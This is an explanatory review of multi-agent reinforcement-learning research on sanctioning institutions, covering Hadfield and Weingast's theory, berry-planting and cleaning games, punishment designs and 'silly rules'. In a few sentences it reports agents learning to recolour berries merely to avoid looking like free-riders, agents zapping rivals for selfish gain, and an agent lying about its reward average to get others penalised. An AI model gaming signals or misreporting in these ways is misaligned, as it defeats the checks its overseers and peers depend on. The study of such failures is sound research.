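# Training reinforcement-learning agents to cooperate with institutions that mark behaviour as not ok, and testing whether the cooperation transfers

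## What a sanctioning institution is and what it is meant to solve

A sanctioning institution is a source that the members of a group treat as the authority on which behaviour to punish. Courts, councils of elders and settled bodies of custom can all be sanctioning institutions. Researchers call them classification institutions, because they sort behaviour into punishable and not punishable and may leave the punishing to others. Some artificial intelligence researchers now build such institutions into simulated worlds of learning agents. They want to know whether agents that learn to consult an institution will cooperate where other agents fail to, and whether the habit carries over to a world with a different rule.

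### The dilemma and its two problems

Each agent in these worlds is a program that learns by trial and error. It follows a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. Google DeepMind (2022) describes how such an agent starts from scratch and keeps changing its policy, typically to obtain more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several of these agents in one environment, where each agent's actions change which actions earn the others reward.

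Suppose ten agents live on a small grid map around a common field. Every round, each agent has ten seeds. It can eat a seed for one point, or sow it to grow two points of food, which all ten agents share equally. A sown seed therefore gives 0.2 points to the sower and 1.8 to the other nine combined. If all ten agents sow everything, each gets 20 points, and if nobody sows, each gets 10. But if one agent eats all its seeds while the other nine sow theirs, it gets 28 points and the others get 18 each. An agent always scores more by eating a seed than by sowing it, whatever the others do.

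Researchers describe such a world as a Markov game. It has a set of states (where each agent stands, what grows in the field), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward for each agent. An agent usually sees only part of the map. It learns to increase its long-run total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

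*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions under which a two-player game of this kind is a social dilemma. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. R must exceed both P and S, 2R must exceed T + S, and players must have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, has both motives. Sowing a field takes many steps, so no single move counts as "cooperating". The paper therefore applies the inequalities to whole policies and their long-run payoffs.

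The temptation to eat while others sow is the free-rider problem. A second problem arises if the seeds are red or green and the field bears a crop only when at least four-fifths of its seeds match. If five agents sow red and five sow green, all ten have cooperated, but the crop fails and each ends with nothing, 10 points less than if nobody had sown. This is the start-up problem. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, took both terms from the social scientists Marwell and Oliver. They point out that the start-up problem gets harder when agents prefer different ways of cooperating. The berry-planting game at the centre of this research, described in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), combines the two problems in much the same way.

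### Punishment and its price

An obvious remedy is to let the agents penalise one another. In these simulations a sanction is usually a "zap" with a beam that takes points from its target. A free-rider at the field gets 28 points instead of the 20 it would get by sowing, so any penalty above 8 makes sowing the better choice. Suppose that a zap takes 9 points from the target and 3 from the agent that fires it. This three-to-one ratio is well within the range that experimenters use with human players.

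| One round at the field | Free-rider | Sower that punishes | Each other sower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sows | 20 (no free-rider) | 20 (no need) | 20 |
| One agent eats its seeds, nobody punishes | 28 | 18 (stays idle) | 18 |
| One agent eats its seeds, one sower zaps it | 19 | 15 | 18 |

The zap works because it leaves the free-rider with 19 points, fewer than the 20 it would have earned by sowing. If it sows from then on, each of the nine sowers gains 2 points a round. But the punisher lost 3 points to bring this about, and the other eight lost nothing. Over several rounds the punisher may recover its loss, but it would still have done better if another sower had zapped the free-rider instead. So each sower does best by waiting for another to act, and if they all wait, free-riding returns. This is the second-order free-rider problem. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment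 on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) adds that the punisher also risks retaliation. Punishing is also harder to learn by trial and error, because the agent loses points as soon as it zaps, while the benefit arrives later, mixed up with the effects of everything that happened in between.

One possible solution is to punish the non-punishers as well. In the payoff analysis in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), ordinary punishers always receive lower payoffs than contributors who leave punishing to others. The analysis also includes stricter punishers, which give up more of their own payoff to penalise those contributors too. This closes the gap only by adding another duty that lowers the payoff of whoever performs it, and some agent must then have a reason to perform that duty.

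Experiments with people show that punishment can also go wrong by raising contributions while leaving the group worse off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) had 7,100 participants play games much like the one at the field under 360 sets of conditions. They paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that did not. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players could give, but lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone does. A second wave found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be chance. The effect varied widely, with efficiency rising from 0.56 to 0.80 in some settings and falling from 0.78 to 0.44 in others.

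Something also has to tie the beam to a rule before learning agents will use it for the common good. In Gathering, one of the two games that Leibo and colleagues built, two agents collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself. But after 40 million steps of training, agents in worlds with scarce apples had become highly aggressive, because removing the rival left more apples for the shooter.

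### Hadfield and Weingast's model

The theory behind this research comes from Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. *What is Law?* (2011), the draft of an article published in 2012, asks whether a group could keep order without police if its ordinary members did the punishing.

Their model has two buyers who deal repeatedly with one seller. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something other than what it promised a buyer, and the buyers can punish it only by boycotting it. Suppose the price is 10, performing properly costs the seller 5.5, and the seller values next period's money at 0.9 of this period's. Over two periods, the seller earns 17.1 if it treats both buyers well. If it cheats one buyer in the first period, it earns 18.55 if only that buyer boycotts it in the second, and 14.5 if both do. The boycott therefore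 deters cheating only if the unharmed buyer joins in, acting as a third-party punisher.

That buyer would join the boycott if it expected to gain more from reduced cheating later than it loses by not buying now. Say the goods are worth 15 to it, and an undeterred seller cheats it one time in five. Its average profit is then 2 a period, against 5 if cheating stopped. Sitting out one period therefore costs it 2, but it can gain up to 3 in every later period. If it can count on the other buyer, it should join even if the shared rule condemns only about 7% of the acts that it would itself call cheating. If it has to start the boycott alone, with even odds that the other will follow, the rule needs to cover about 31%. Hadfield and Weingast call a rule "sufficiently convergent" with a buyer's own judgement when it covers enough of that buyer's grievances to make joining worthwhile, and the rule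 must do so for each buyer whose help is needed.

A buyer carries out the threat to boycott to protect its future profits, and it doesn't need to care about justice to do so. If it keeps trading with a seller that has broken the rule, everyone concludes that the rule no longer serves that buyer and that no joint boycott will happen again, so cheating resumes. Hadfield and Weingast deliberately left out punishment for buyers who fail to punish. They thought it hard to give any independent reason for following such a strategy, which also presupposes that everybody already agrees on what counts as cheating.

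That agreement is the part of the problem they emphasise most. In their model, each buyer has a private sense of what the contract required, which the others cannot easily work out. Two buyers who are willing to punish but act on their private judgements will boycott at different times, so each loses money without deterring the seller. The seller, in turn, cannot avoid offences it cannot predict. A classification institution removes this obstacle by making it common knowledge which acts are punishable, so everyone knows which acts they are and knows that everyone else knows.

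When agents punish without a shared rule, free-riding can become the safest course. In the field, if five agents zap anyone who sows red and the other five zap anyone who sows green, an agent gets zapped whichever colour it sows and escapes only by eating its seeds. Alsobay and colleagues found that whether players had a chat window predicted the effect of punishment better than any other feature of the game. This only hints that a shared rule matters, because they did not test whether players used the chat to agree on what to punish.

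An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute says the theory shifts attention from compliance to punishment. Once ordinary agents punish the same behaviour, self-interested agents comply to avoid the predictable penalty. *Altared Environments*, by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, describes the resulting order as stable when most agents mostly comply and so escape punishment.

The theory is weaker for larger groups. With two buyers, a boycott needs both and any lapse is visible, so neither can wait for someone else to act. In a group of a thousand, one missing boycotter changes little. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) models groups of 100 but avoids this problem by fixing in advance which members punish. In its simulations, the victim of a possible violation gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Ignoring the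 payoff lost by signalling that one will punish, membership is therefore worthwhile only while more than half the members are punishers. Members who come to believe that the share has fallen too low leave, and the group can collapse even when that belief is false.

Some early evidence suggests that real people make their help conditional on the institution. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield described fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. Her team asked people whether they would help a man collect three goats the elders had awarded him. Respondents felt less obliged to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing their meeting in all the villages. The cases were hypothetical, and the team was still analysing the data at the time of the interview.

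### The research aim

Hadfield's Normativity Lab wants to apply this theory to learning agents. Hadfield's *Current Research* describes a simulated grid world in which a special location serves as the classification institution. Trivedi and colleagues call this location an altar. It represents the behaviour that is "not ok", which varies, and agents receive rewards for sanctioning that behaviour in others. The lab aims to train agents that "look for this institution in any environment" and so settle more quickly on behaviour that benefits both the individual and the group.

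In their 2012 model, Hadfield and Weingast derived the motive to punish from each buyer's own future profits, whereas here the designers supply it through rewards. At the field, a bonus of 5 points for each correct zap would turn the punisher's loss of 3 into a gain of 2, removing the second-order free-rider problem by assumption. That simplification is reasonable for studying how agents learn what to punish, but it leaves open who would provide the bonus outside a simulation.

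The design depends largely on the rule being variable, because an agent gains by checking the special location only if the rule changes from one world to the next. If the location always showed red, an agent could learn to sow red and zap everyone else without ever looking at it.

### Why not write the values in?

Developers of language models mostly train a model instead on people's choices between possible answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on a written list of principles (constitutional AI). Hadfield thinks both methods are inherently limited because human norms keep changing, differ from group to group and are never fully specified. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she told Schmidt Sciences, meaning that they emerge from how the members of a group respond to one another and change when those responses change. Trivedi and colleagues also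 object that developers lack the legitimacy to choose the norms.

In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) gave the example of a worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room. The worker walks around a vase in his path, even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because he can predict how an employer, a court or the neighbours would react if he broke it. A robot that had learned only the reward for boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield calls the worker's ability normative competence, roughly the capacity to find out what a community punishes and act accordingly.

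An audience member objected that each person presumably carries a model of these shared institutions in their head, which developers could extract by the usual methods. Hadfield agreed, but replied that such a copy goes out of date. Her example was mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, a norm that changed too fast for any stored version to keep up. Her reply is convincing for norms that change quickly, but less so for prohibitions that hardly change, such as the one on killing. A fixed value might work well for those, and the agent would not have to find a sound institution to consult.

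That last condition matters because the model guarantees order but not justice. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that if two members of an elite can together deter the seller, a stable rule may ignore the wrongs that a peasant suffers. Vinitsky and colleagues likewise note that social norms can entrench inefficiency or discrimination. An agent that reliably enforces whatever rule the local authority displays will also enforce bad rules.

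The programme is a bet that the skill of consulting institutions generalises better than knowledge of particular norms. Hadfield argued in the talk that an agent learning the norms themselves would need a separate rule for every context and every group. Institutions and the processes around them are fewer and more alike, so the skill of consulting them should carry across contexts "and maybe across groups". For example, an agent that has learned to sow red will fail where the rule is to sow green, but one that has learned to find the special location and read it can discover the new rule in one trip. Transfer is most likely when new worlds mark their authority in the same way as the old ones. An agent could become expert at reading one kind of sign without acquiring a general habit of looking for whoever decides, and so fail to recognise the authority of village elders, who are not marked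 by a special location.

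## Building the game: a dilemma, visible behaviour and a way to punish

An institution can help only in a game where agents do badly without one. The game also needs work that benefits everybody, several incompatible ways of doing it, a visible trace of who has done what, and an action that hurts its target. Vinitsky and colleagues used two games that have all of these features. Trivedi and colleagues later added their altar to one of them, Allelopathic Harvest.

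### Planting and eating berries

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a grid map with 384 berry plants, each red, green or blue. At every step an agent can move, turn, or fire either a zapping beam or one of three planting beams. A planting beam reaches three squares ahead and changes the first berry it meets to the beam's colour. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it. Eight of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight prefer green in the same way. No agent prefers blue, and planting earns no points. Each agent sees only an 11-by-11 window, most of it in front of the agent.

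The more plants share a colour, the faster they bear fruit. On each step, an empty plant produces a berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. With 128 plants of each colour, an empty plant takes about 3,100 steps on average to produce a berry. If all 384 plants are red, it takes about 1,040, and the whole field yields up to 37 berries every 100 steps instead of 12.

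A full monoculture therefore yields three times as many berries as an equal split. If an equal split yields one berry per agent, an agent that prefers green and eats the colours in the proportions in which they grow earns 1.33 points there (a third of a berry at 2 points and two-thirds at 1). In an all-red field it earns 3 points, although red is not its favourite.

| Field | Points to an agent that prefers red | Points to an agent that prefers green |
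|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Half red, half green | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |

Splitting the field evenly between red and green is worse for both groups than planting it all in the other group's favourite colour, and worse even than planting it all blue, which neither group prefers. If every agent managed to eat only its favourite colour, the split field would be worth 3 points to each, which only matches a field of only the other group's favourite. The start-up problem is that every agent gains from agreement on any colour, but the groups disagree about which one. While they replant each other's berries, they all stay near the top row of the table.

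Agents have a reason to free-ride because planting takes time, while the extra berries go to whoever reaches them first. Suppose half the field is red and the rest is split evenly between green and blue. Turning one green plant red adds about half a berry to the field's total yield over the next 1,000 steps. If all sixteen agents share that equally, the planter gets about 0.03 of a berry, so an agent with a ripe berry a few squares away gains more by eating it than by planting.

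*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* describes the game's original version, which has 24 agents and five colours and let Köster and colleagues study the two problems separately. When all the agents had the same taste, they still stopped adding to the most common colour once it covered about 58% of the field, although they would all have gained from spreading it more widely. When four groups had different tastes, returns fell further and the agents zapped each other more. But when the four groups started in an all-yellow field, they left it alone and ate as much as the game allows, so the difficulty lies in reaching a monoculture.

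That 58% does not carry over to other versions, because they define growth differently. In the original, ripening accelerates as a colour spreads. Vinitsky and colleagues made the ripening rate rise linearly with the number of plants of the same colour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a suite of multi-agent test worlds, does the same at twice the rate. In *Altared Environments*, ripening is proportional to the share of the largest colour. Both linear rules give the threefold gain for a full monoculture, but they give different yields for mixed fields. If the agents turn a tenth of an evenly split field red, the yield rises by 30% when every plant ripens according to the largest share, and by less than 5% when each colour ripens according to its own share. The own-share rule therefore gives the first planters much less incentive,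 which makes the start-up problem harder.

### Cleaning up one kind of pollution

The other game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has apples worth 1 point to every agent and two kinds of pollution that agents can remove with a cleaning beam. Apples grow faster the bigger the difference between the amounts of the two kinds. If the map starts with 100 polluted squares of each kind, cleaning 60 squares of one kind makes apples grow, but the same amount of work split evenly between the two kinds produces none.

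An apple gives the same reward whichever kind of pollution an agent has cleaned, so differing tastes don't divide the group as they do in the berry game. The agents mainly have to settle on the same kind to clean. But free-riding is at least as tempting, because pollution starts coming back a while after an agent has cleaned a square, whereas a berry plant keeps its colour until somebody changes it.

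### Making behaviour visible

An agent that meets another beside a ripe berry has usually not seen what the other did earlier. In the games built by Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent's colour shows its earlier behaviour, which they compare to chocolate on the face of a child who has stolen a cookie. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, an agent that cleans one kind of pollution takes that pollution's colour, and an agent that keeps eating without working turns grey. In a mostly red field, a grey agent is probably a free-rider and a green one is working against the majority.

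The rule for when an agent turns grey took some tuning. In a nearly uniform field, an honest planter soon runs out of berries to change. If it turned grey at its next meal, others would take it for a free-rider. In an early version, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. The designers therefore made an agent turn grey after a meal with probability 1 − m, where m is the monoculture fraction. The probability is two in three in an evenly split field and one in twenty when 95% of the berries match. In the cleaning game, an agent turns grey when it eats its 21st apple since it last cleaned.

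This solution makes free-riders harder to spot. An agent eats 1/(1 − m) berries on average before it turns grey, which is 1.5 berries in the evenly split field and 20 when m is 95%. So an agent can plant one berry and then free-ride for a long time without turning grey, just when the incentive to free-ride is strongest. The damage is probably small, since a nearly complete monoculture needs little further planting.

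The marks also limit which behaviours a rule can cover. Agents can learn to punish planting green because it leaves a colour, but they would find it much harder to punish taking more than one's share, which leaves no mark of its own.

### What a zap does

A sanction can take the target's time, its points or both. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents can fire a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps, and neither side directly gains or loses points. Perolat and colleagues consider this more realistic than a fine because it has an effect within the game. But it also gives every agent a selfish reason to fire, as the similar beam in Gathering did.

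The alternative is an immediate fine. In the berry game of Trivedi and colleagues, a zap takes 10 points from the target and leaves it in place. Agents learn more easily from this because the loss directly follows the offence, and the fine doesn't remove a competitor. However, an agent hit by a stray zap loses as many points as an offender.

Vinitsky and colleagues combined the two, in a design close to an earlier game with a poisonous berry. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it visibly. If any agent zaps the target again within 50 steps, the target loses 10 points and leaves the game for another 25 steps. Otherwise the mark fades. Even in a full monoculture, an agent with an equal share gets only about one berry every 43 steps, so a 25-step freeze makes it miss roughly half a berry. The second zap takes away the value of ten ordinary berries, or more than 400 steps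 of eating. A single mistaken zap therefore does little harm, and the heavy penalty usually falls on agents whose behaviour gets them zapped repeatedly.

Designers must also decide how much the punisher loses by punishing. In most of these worlds it loses only the time it takes to aim. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make the punisher lose as much as the target in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, and set the amount in each game just high enough to cancel the gain from defecting. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, the punisher's loss is unusually large, at 10 points to the target's 3.

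| Design | What the target suffers | What the punisher pays |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Removal for 25 steps | Time only |
| Köster and colleagues | Removal for 200 steps | Time only, and no further zap for 200 steps |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | First a 25-step freeze and a mark; on a second hit within 50 steps, 10 points and removal for 25 steps | Time only |
| Trivedi and colleagues, without a rule | 10 points at once | Time only |
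| Dasgupta and Musolesi | 3 points | 10 points, with a repayment if the target had defected |
| Tang and colleagues | A fine that grows with the offence, up to between 0.4 and 2.1 points depending on the game | The same amount |

### Zapping for berries

The selfish zapping seen in Gathering can even help the group by accident. In a game built by Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents collect apples. The apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped. Over about 900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, the agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam because they gained nothing from it. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.

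From about episode 1,500, the agents learned that tagging a rival left more apples for the tagger. Tagging spread, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. A tagged agent was out of the game for 25 steps and picked no apples, which gave the trees time to recover. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the agents went on exhausting the apples.

The beam partly solved the dilemma, without anybody enforcing restraint. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, that agent drove the others out of one area and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted the rest of the map. On maps with walled areas that an agent could easily guard, rewards became much more unequal. Late in training, an agent earned more with a tagging policy than without one, whatever the others did. The group, however, would have earned most if seven of the twelve had refrained from tagging.

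This accidental remedy works in the apple game because too many agents harvest, but the same habit of zapping does harm in the berry game, where too few agents plant. Köster and colleagues found that their agents settled on a colour more thoroughly when nobody could zap. When walls divided the map into four quarters, making it harder to get away from rivals, the agents zapped each other more.

If a zap fines its target instead of removing it, agents no longer gain by zapping a rival, but they still have no reason to zap the right one. Trivedi and colleagues ran a "free sanctioning" condition in which a zap took 10 points from its target and none from the punisher, and no rule defined what to punish. The sixteen agents failed to make any colour dominant and earned less than agents in the conditions with a rule. The researchers attributed this to the agents having no signal from which to learn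 meaningful enforcement.

Language models can also punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters played a contribution game with costly punishment. They punished high contributors more than low ones, and contributions fell slightly. People sometimes punish generous players too, often in retaliation, but retaliation did not explain the models' choices.

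### Paying for punishment, or building it in

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether agents would learn to punish defectors if doing so gained them points. Five agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition twenty times. An agent that spent 10 points punishing a defector got back 7 under one scheme and 12 under the other. Under both schemes, it got nothing back for punishing a cooperator.

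When punishing brought a net loss of 3 points, agents never learned to punish and cooperation never took hold, even when a good reputation could win an agent more partners. When a repayment turned that loss into a net gain of 2, every version of the game ended in cooperation. But agents could also learn from the repayment whom to punish, so it was in effect a hidden rule. The experiment therefore supports rewarding correct enforcement more than it supports punishment as such.

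The results also depended on who did the punishing. When agents could punish only their own partners (direct punishment), they punished cooperators widely at first, and cooperation took off only around episode 350. When uninvolved agents did the punishing, cooperation rose sooner and ended higher, but some punishment of cooperators persisted to the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest this happened because defectors became rare before every agent had learned to recognise them. Because cooperators were still being punished, total reward was lower than under direct punishment, even though agents cooperated more. Allowing both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation but the lowest total reward, since each interaction offered twice as many chances for a mistake that reduced reward.

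Tang and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for punishing is unrealistic, so they build punishment into the agent. Each agent trains an extra network to predict which action by a given neighbour would hurt it most. If the neighbour takes an action that the network rates as more harmful than average, the agent fines the neighbour, and the fine grows with the rating. At first the agent punishes every such action, but it punishes less often if earlier fines have not reduced the neighbour's defections.

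A simple contribution game shows how large a fine has to be. Five players each have 1 point to put into a pot, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its point, losing 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor by δ, a player does better by contributing when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so each fine must be above 0.1. In the simulations, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less, so learning agents evidently need a fine further above 0.1 than the calculation implies.

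The researchers then tried four grid games, with five training runs for each. In the Coin Game, each of two agents gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Standard learners given a punishing action mostly kept taking each other's coins. Agents that earn a bonus for punishing as their group does learned to punish everything and never learned to collect coins. The new agents avoided each other's coins and earned a collective reward of 24.6. When the researchers swapped the trained network for a random one, the reward dropped to 0.01. The same swap in a game about clearing snow reduced the reward from 119.6 to 31.8. Making the agents punish every offence, without easing off when fines failed, changed almost nothing in either game.

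So choosing the right target mattered far more than rationing the punishment, at least among agents that respond to it. But the method avoids two of the problems that an institution is supposed to solve. First, a formula sets the fines, so an agent cannot learn to leave punishment to others. Second, each agent judges behaviour by the harm to itself, which works when everyone dislikes the same thing, such as the theft of a coin. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents could well disagree about what to punish, with one that prefers red berries fining those that plant green while its neighbour fines those that plant red.

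A penalty can also become too small or too large when other rewards change. Losing 10 points is a strong deterrent if a berry is worth 1 or 2 points, and a weak one if it is worth 100. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, using agents that reward or penalise each other. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In one existing method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 here to offset the gain from defecting. If all the payoffs triple, the players face the same dilemma, but a token worth 1 is no longer enough.

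Their alternative, DRIVE, scales the incentive with the rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the one it was sent, and this difference changes both agents' payoffs. If one player keeps exploiting the other, the defector reports 0, the victim replies −3, and the two end up with each other's payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator then yields −3, while cooperating with one yields −1, and cooperating remains better if all rewards are multiplied by ten.

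Altmann and colleagues ran each experiment twenty times, making rewards rise steadily, decay, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation when rewards rose, decayed or jumped, and recovered from brief dips when they oscillated. The fixed tokens did about as well as DRIVE while rewards stayed constant, but when rewards changed, the tokens maintained cooperation only in an apple-harvesting game with a steady rise. In the other cases cooperation fell, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives. However, DRIVE depends on honest reports, and an agent that lies about its average can cause others to be penalised unfairly.

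### How selfish zapping shows in the data

The number of zaps is a poor measure of whether agents are enforcing anything. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues compared ordinary learners with agents that learn a norm from the group's punishments. The second group came closer to a monoculture and earned more. Both groups used about the same total number of zaps, but they used them differently.

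The better measure is how likely an agent of each colour is to get zapped. If six zaps hit a group of twelve red agents and four hit a group of four grey ones, the red agents have taken more hits in total, but only one for every two agents, compared with one for every grey agent. Vinitsky and colleagues calculate two differences in this rate. The difference between grey agents and those that planted the most common colour shows whether free-riding is punished. The difference between agents that planted the second most common colour and those that planted the most common shows whether backing a rival colour is punished. If agents zap whoever stands nearest to a ripe berry, both differences should be close to zero, and an agent cannot reduce its risk by changing what it plants.

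Trivedi and colleagues count zaps as correct, incorrect or blank (hitting nobody). They count blank zaps separately because agents fire them often, without penalty, and they would otherwise dominate the total. To separate correct from incorrect zaps, the experimenters first have to decide which colour is right.

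## Choosing what the rule forbids

In the berry-planting game, the designer can choose red or green at random, because a field of either colour yields the same number of berries. In other games, one rule is clearly better than the others, though the agents may be unable to work out why. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a game of this kind, built around a poisonous berry. The group did better with the useful rule than without it, and for part of training it did better still when a second, pointless rule was added.

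### A taboo on a poisonous berry

Eight agents forage for 1,000 steps on a map of 33 by 12 squares. Berries come in 24 colours, and eating one earns 4 points. They grow back so fast that the agents do not compete for them, so this game, unlike the earlier ones, has no social dilemma over food. Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one still gets 4 points, but from 100 steps later, each berry it eats earns only 1 point.

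By that time the agent has eaten many other berries and met other agents, and any of these could have caused its loss. This is called a credit assignment problem. The delay also makes the loss count for less. These agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a point lost 100 steps from now counts for 0.37 of a point.

The researchers compared three conditions. The first has no rule. In the second, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot, and the others gain points by zapping it. In the third, a harmless berry is also taboo, with the same mark and payoffs. This added taboo is a silly rule, because breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

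| Target of the zap | Agent that fires | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

A successful zap removes the mark. Both taboos are hidden rules: the environment enforces them through these payoffs and never displays them, so an agent can find out what is taboo only by getting zapped. (Trivedi and colleagues use a hidden rule as the baseline for their altar.)

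Each population had twelve agents with separate neural networks, and each episode used eight of them, chosen at random. The researchers trained five populations without a rule and fifteen under each of the other two conditions, for about a billion steps.

Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall. With either set of taboos, it soon fell well below that level. The taboo works by turning a remote harm into an immediate penalty. A zap ten steps after the meal counts for almost 32 of its 35 points, far more than the 4 points from the berry. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives the same explanation. After initial learning, the group's total reward was also higher with a rule than without one, even after subtracting the points lost to zapping.

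The agents learned their skills in a definite order. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, and did so fastest where there was no rule and zapping was never rewarded. With a rule, zapping at random has a positive expected reward only if more than four in seven targets are marked, which is unlikely early in training. Next, hits on marked agents rose steeply as the agents learned to recognise a mark, chase the agent carrying it and aim. The agents began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits then declined because there were fewer offenders. Compliance had to come last because an agent has little reason to avoid taboo berries until its neighbours reliably punish it for eating them.

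### Why a pointless rule can help

Adding a silly rule gives agents more practice at punishing. If all 24 colours are equally common, an agent that eats whatever it finds breaks a rule with one berry in 24 under one taboo and one in 12 under two, so the other agents meet marked agents more often. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice on one kind of offender helps with the other. Compliance does not carry over, because an agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid.

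The results fit this account. Early in training, populations with the silly rule ate more taboo berries and punished more than the populations with one taboo. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many of the berries around them were taboo, and they spent less time poisoned.

Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards in each. The populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, roughly from 300 million to 600 million steps. The advantage in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after a correction for ten comparisons. They found no significant benefit in the other periods, so the silly rule made learning faster but did not clearly improve the final result.

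The researchers also took agents out of training at various points and put each one in a room with only a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule zapped the marked agent sooner and avoided the pink berry more. This rules out the possibility that they behaved better only because of the other agents around them at the time.

Within each condition, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker with two (−0.39), where it could be due to chance. Such correlations might also arise because some populations learn everything faster. The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the experimenters chose which populations got the extra rule.

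### When the silly rule costs too much

Whenever an agent punishes a violation of the silly rule, the group loses 20 points, the value of five berries. Preventing one poisoning saves 3 points on every berry the agent would have eaten while poisoned. The group therefore gains points overall if the practice from this extra zap prevents at least one poisoning during which the agent would have eaten seven or more berries.

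The silly rule is likely to help in the middle of training, when agents still eat pink berries and are still learning to punish. If the enforcers were already competent, or got plenty of practice from violations of the useful rule alone, the silly rule would only be a burden. It would also be a greater burden where food is scarce. Here, agents lost almost nothing by giving up one harmless colour out of 24.

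### Silly rules as evidence of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a different argument for silly rules. Their agents already know the rules and need no practice at punishing. But they are unsure how many other agents will punish, and silly rules give them more chances to find out.

The motivating example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. Much of this seems to have no practical use, and on nine hunting trips in one season the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. But the others mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers. Anyone who watches this learns, without having to wait for a serious offence, that the group notices and punishes violations.

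In the model, silly interactions are added to the important ones. When nine in ten interactions are silly, a member observes ten bystanders for every important interaction and learns whether each one is a punisher. This is most useful to members whose estimates rest on little evidence. Suppose a member initially estimates that 60% of the group are punishers. If that estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 observations, meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 59%. If it rests on the equivalent of two, the same encounter lowers it to 40%, below the 50% needed to make membership worthwhile. With many silly rules, the member can correct a mistaken estimate before many important interactions have taken place.

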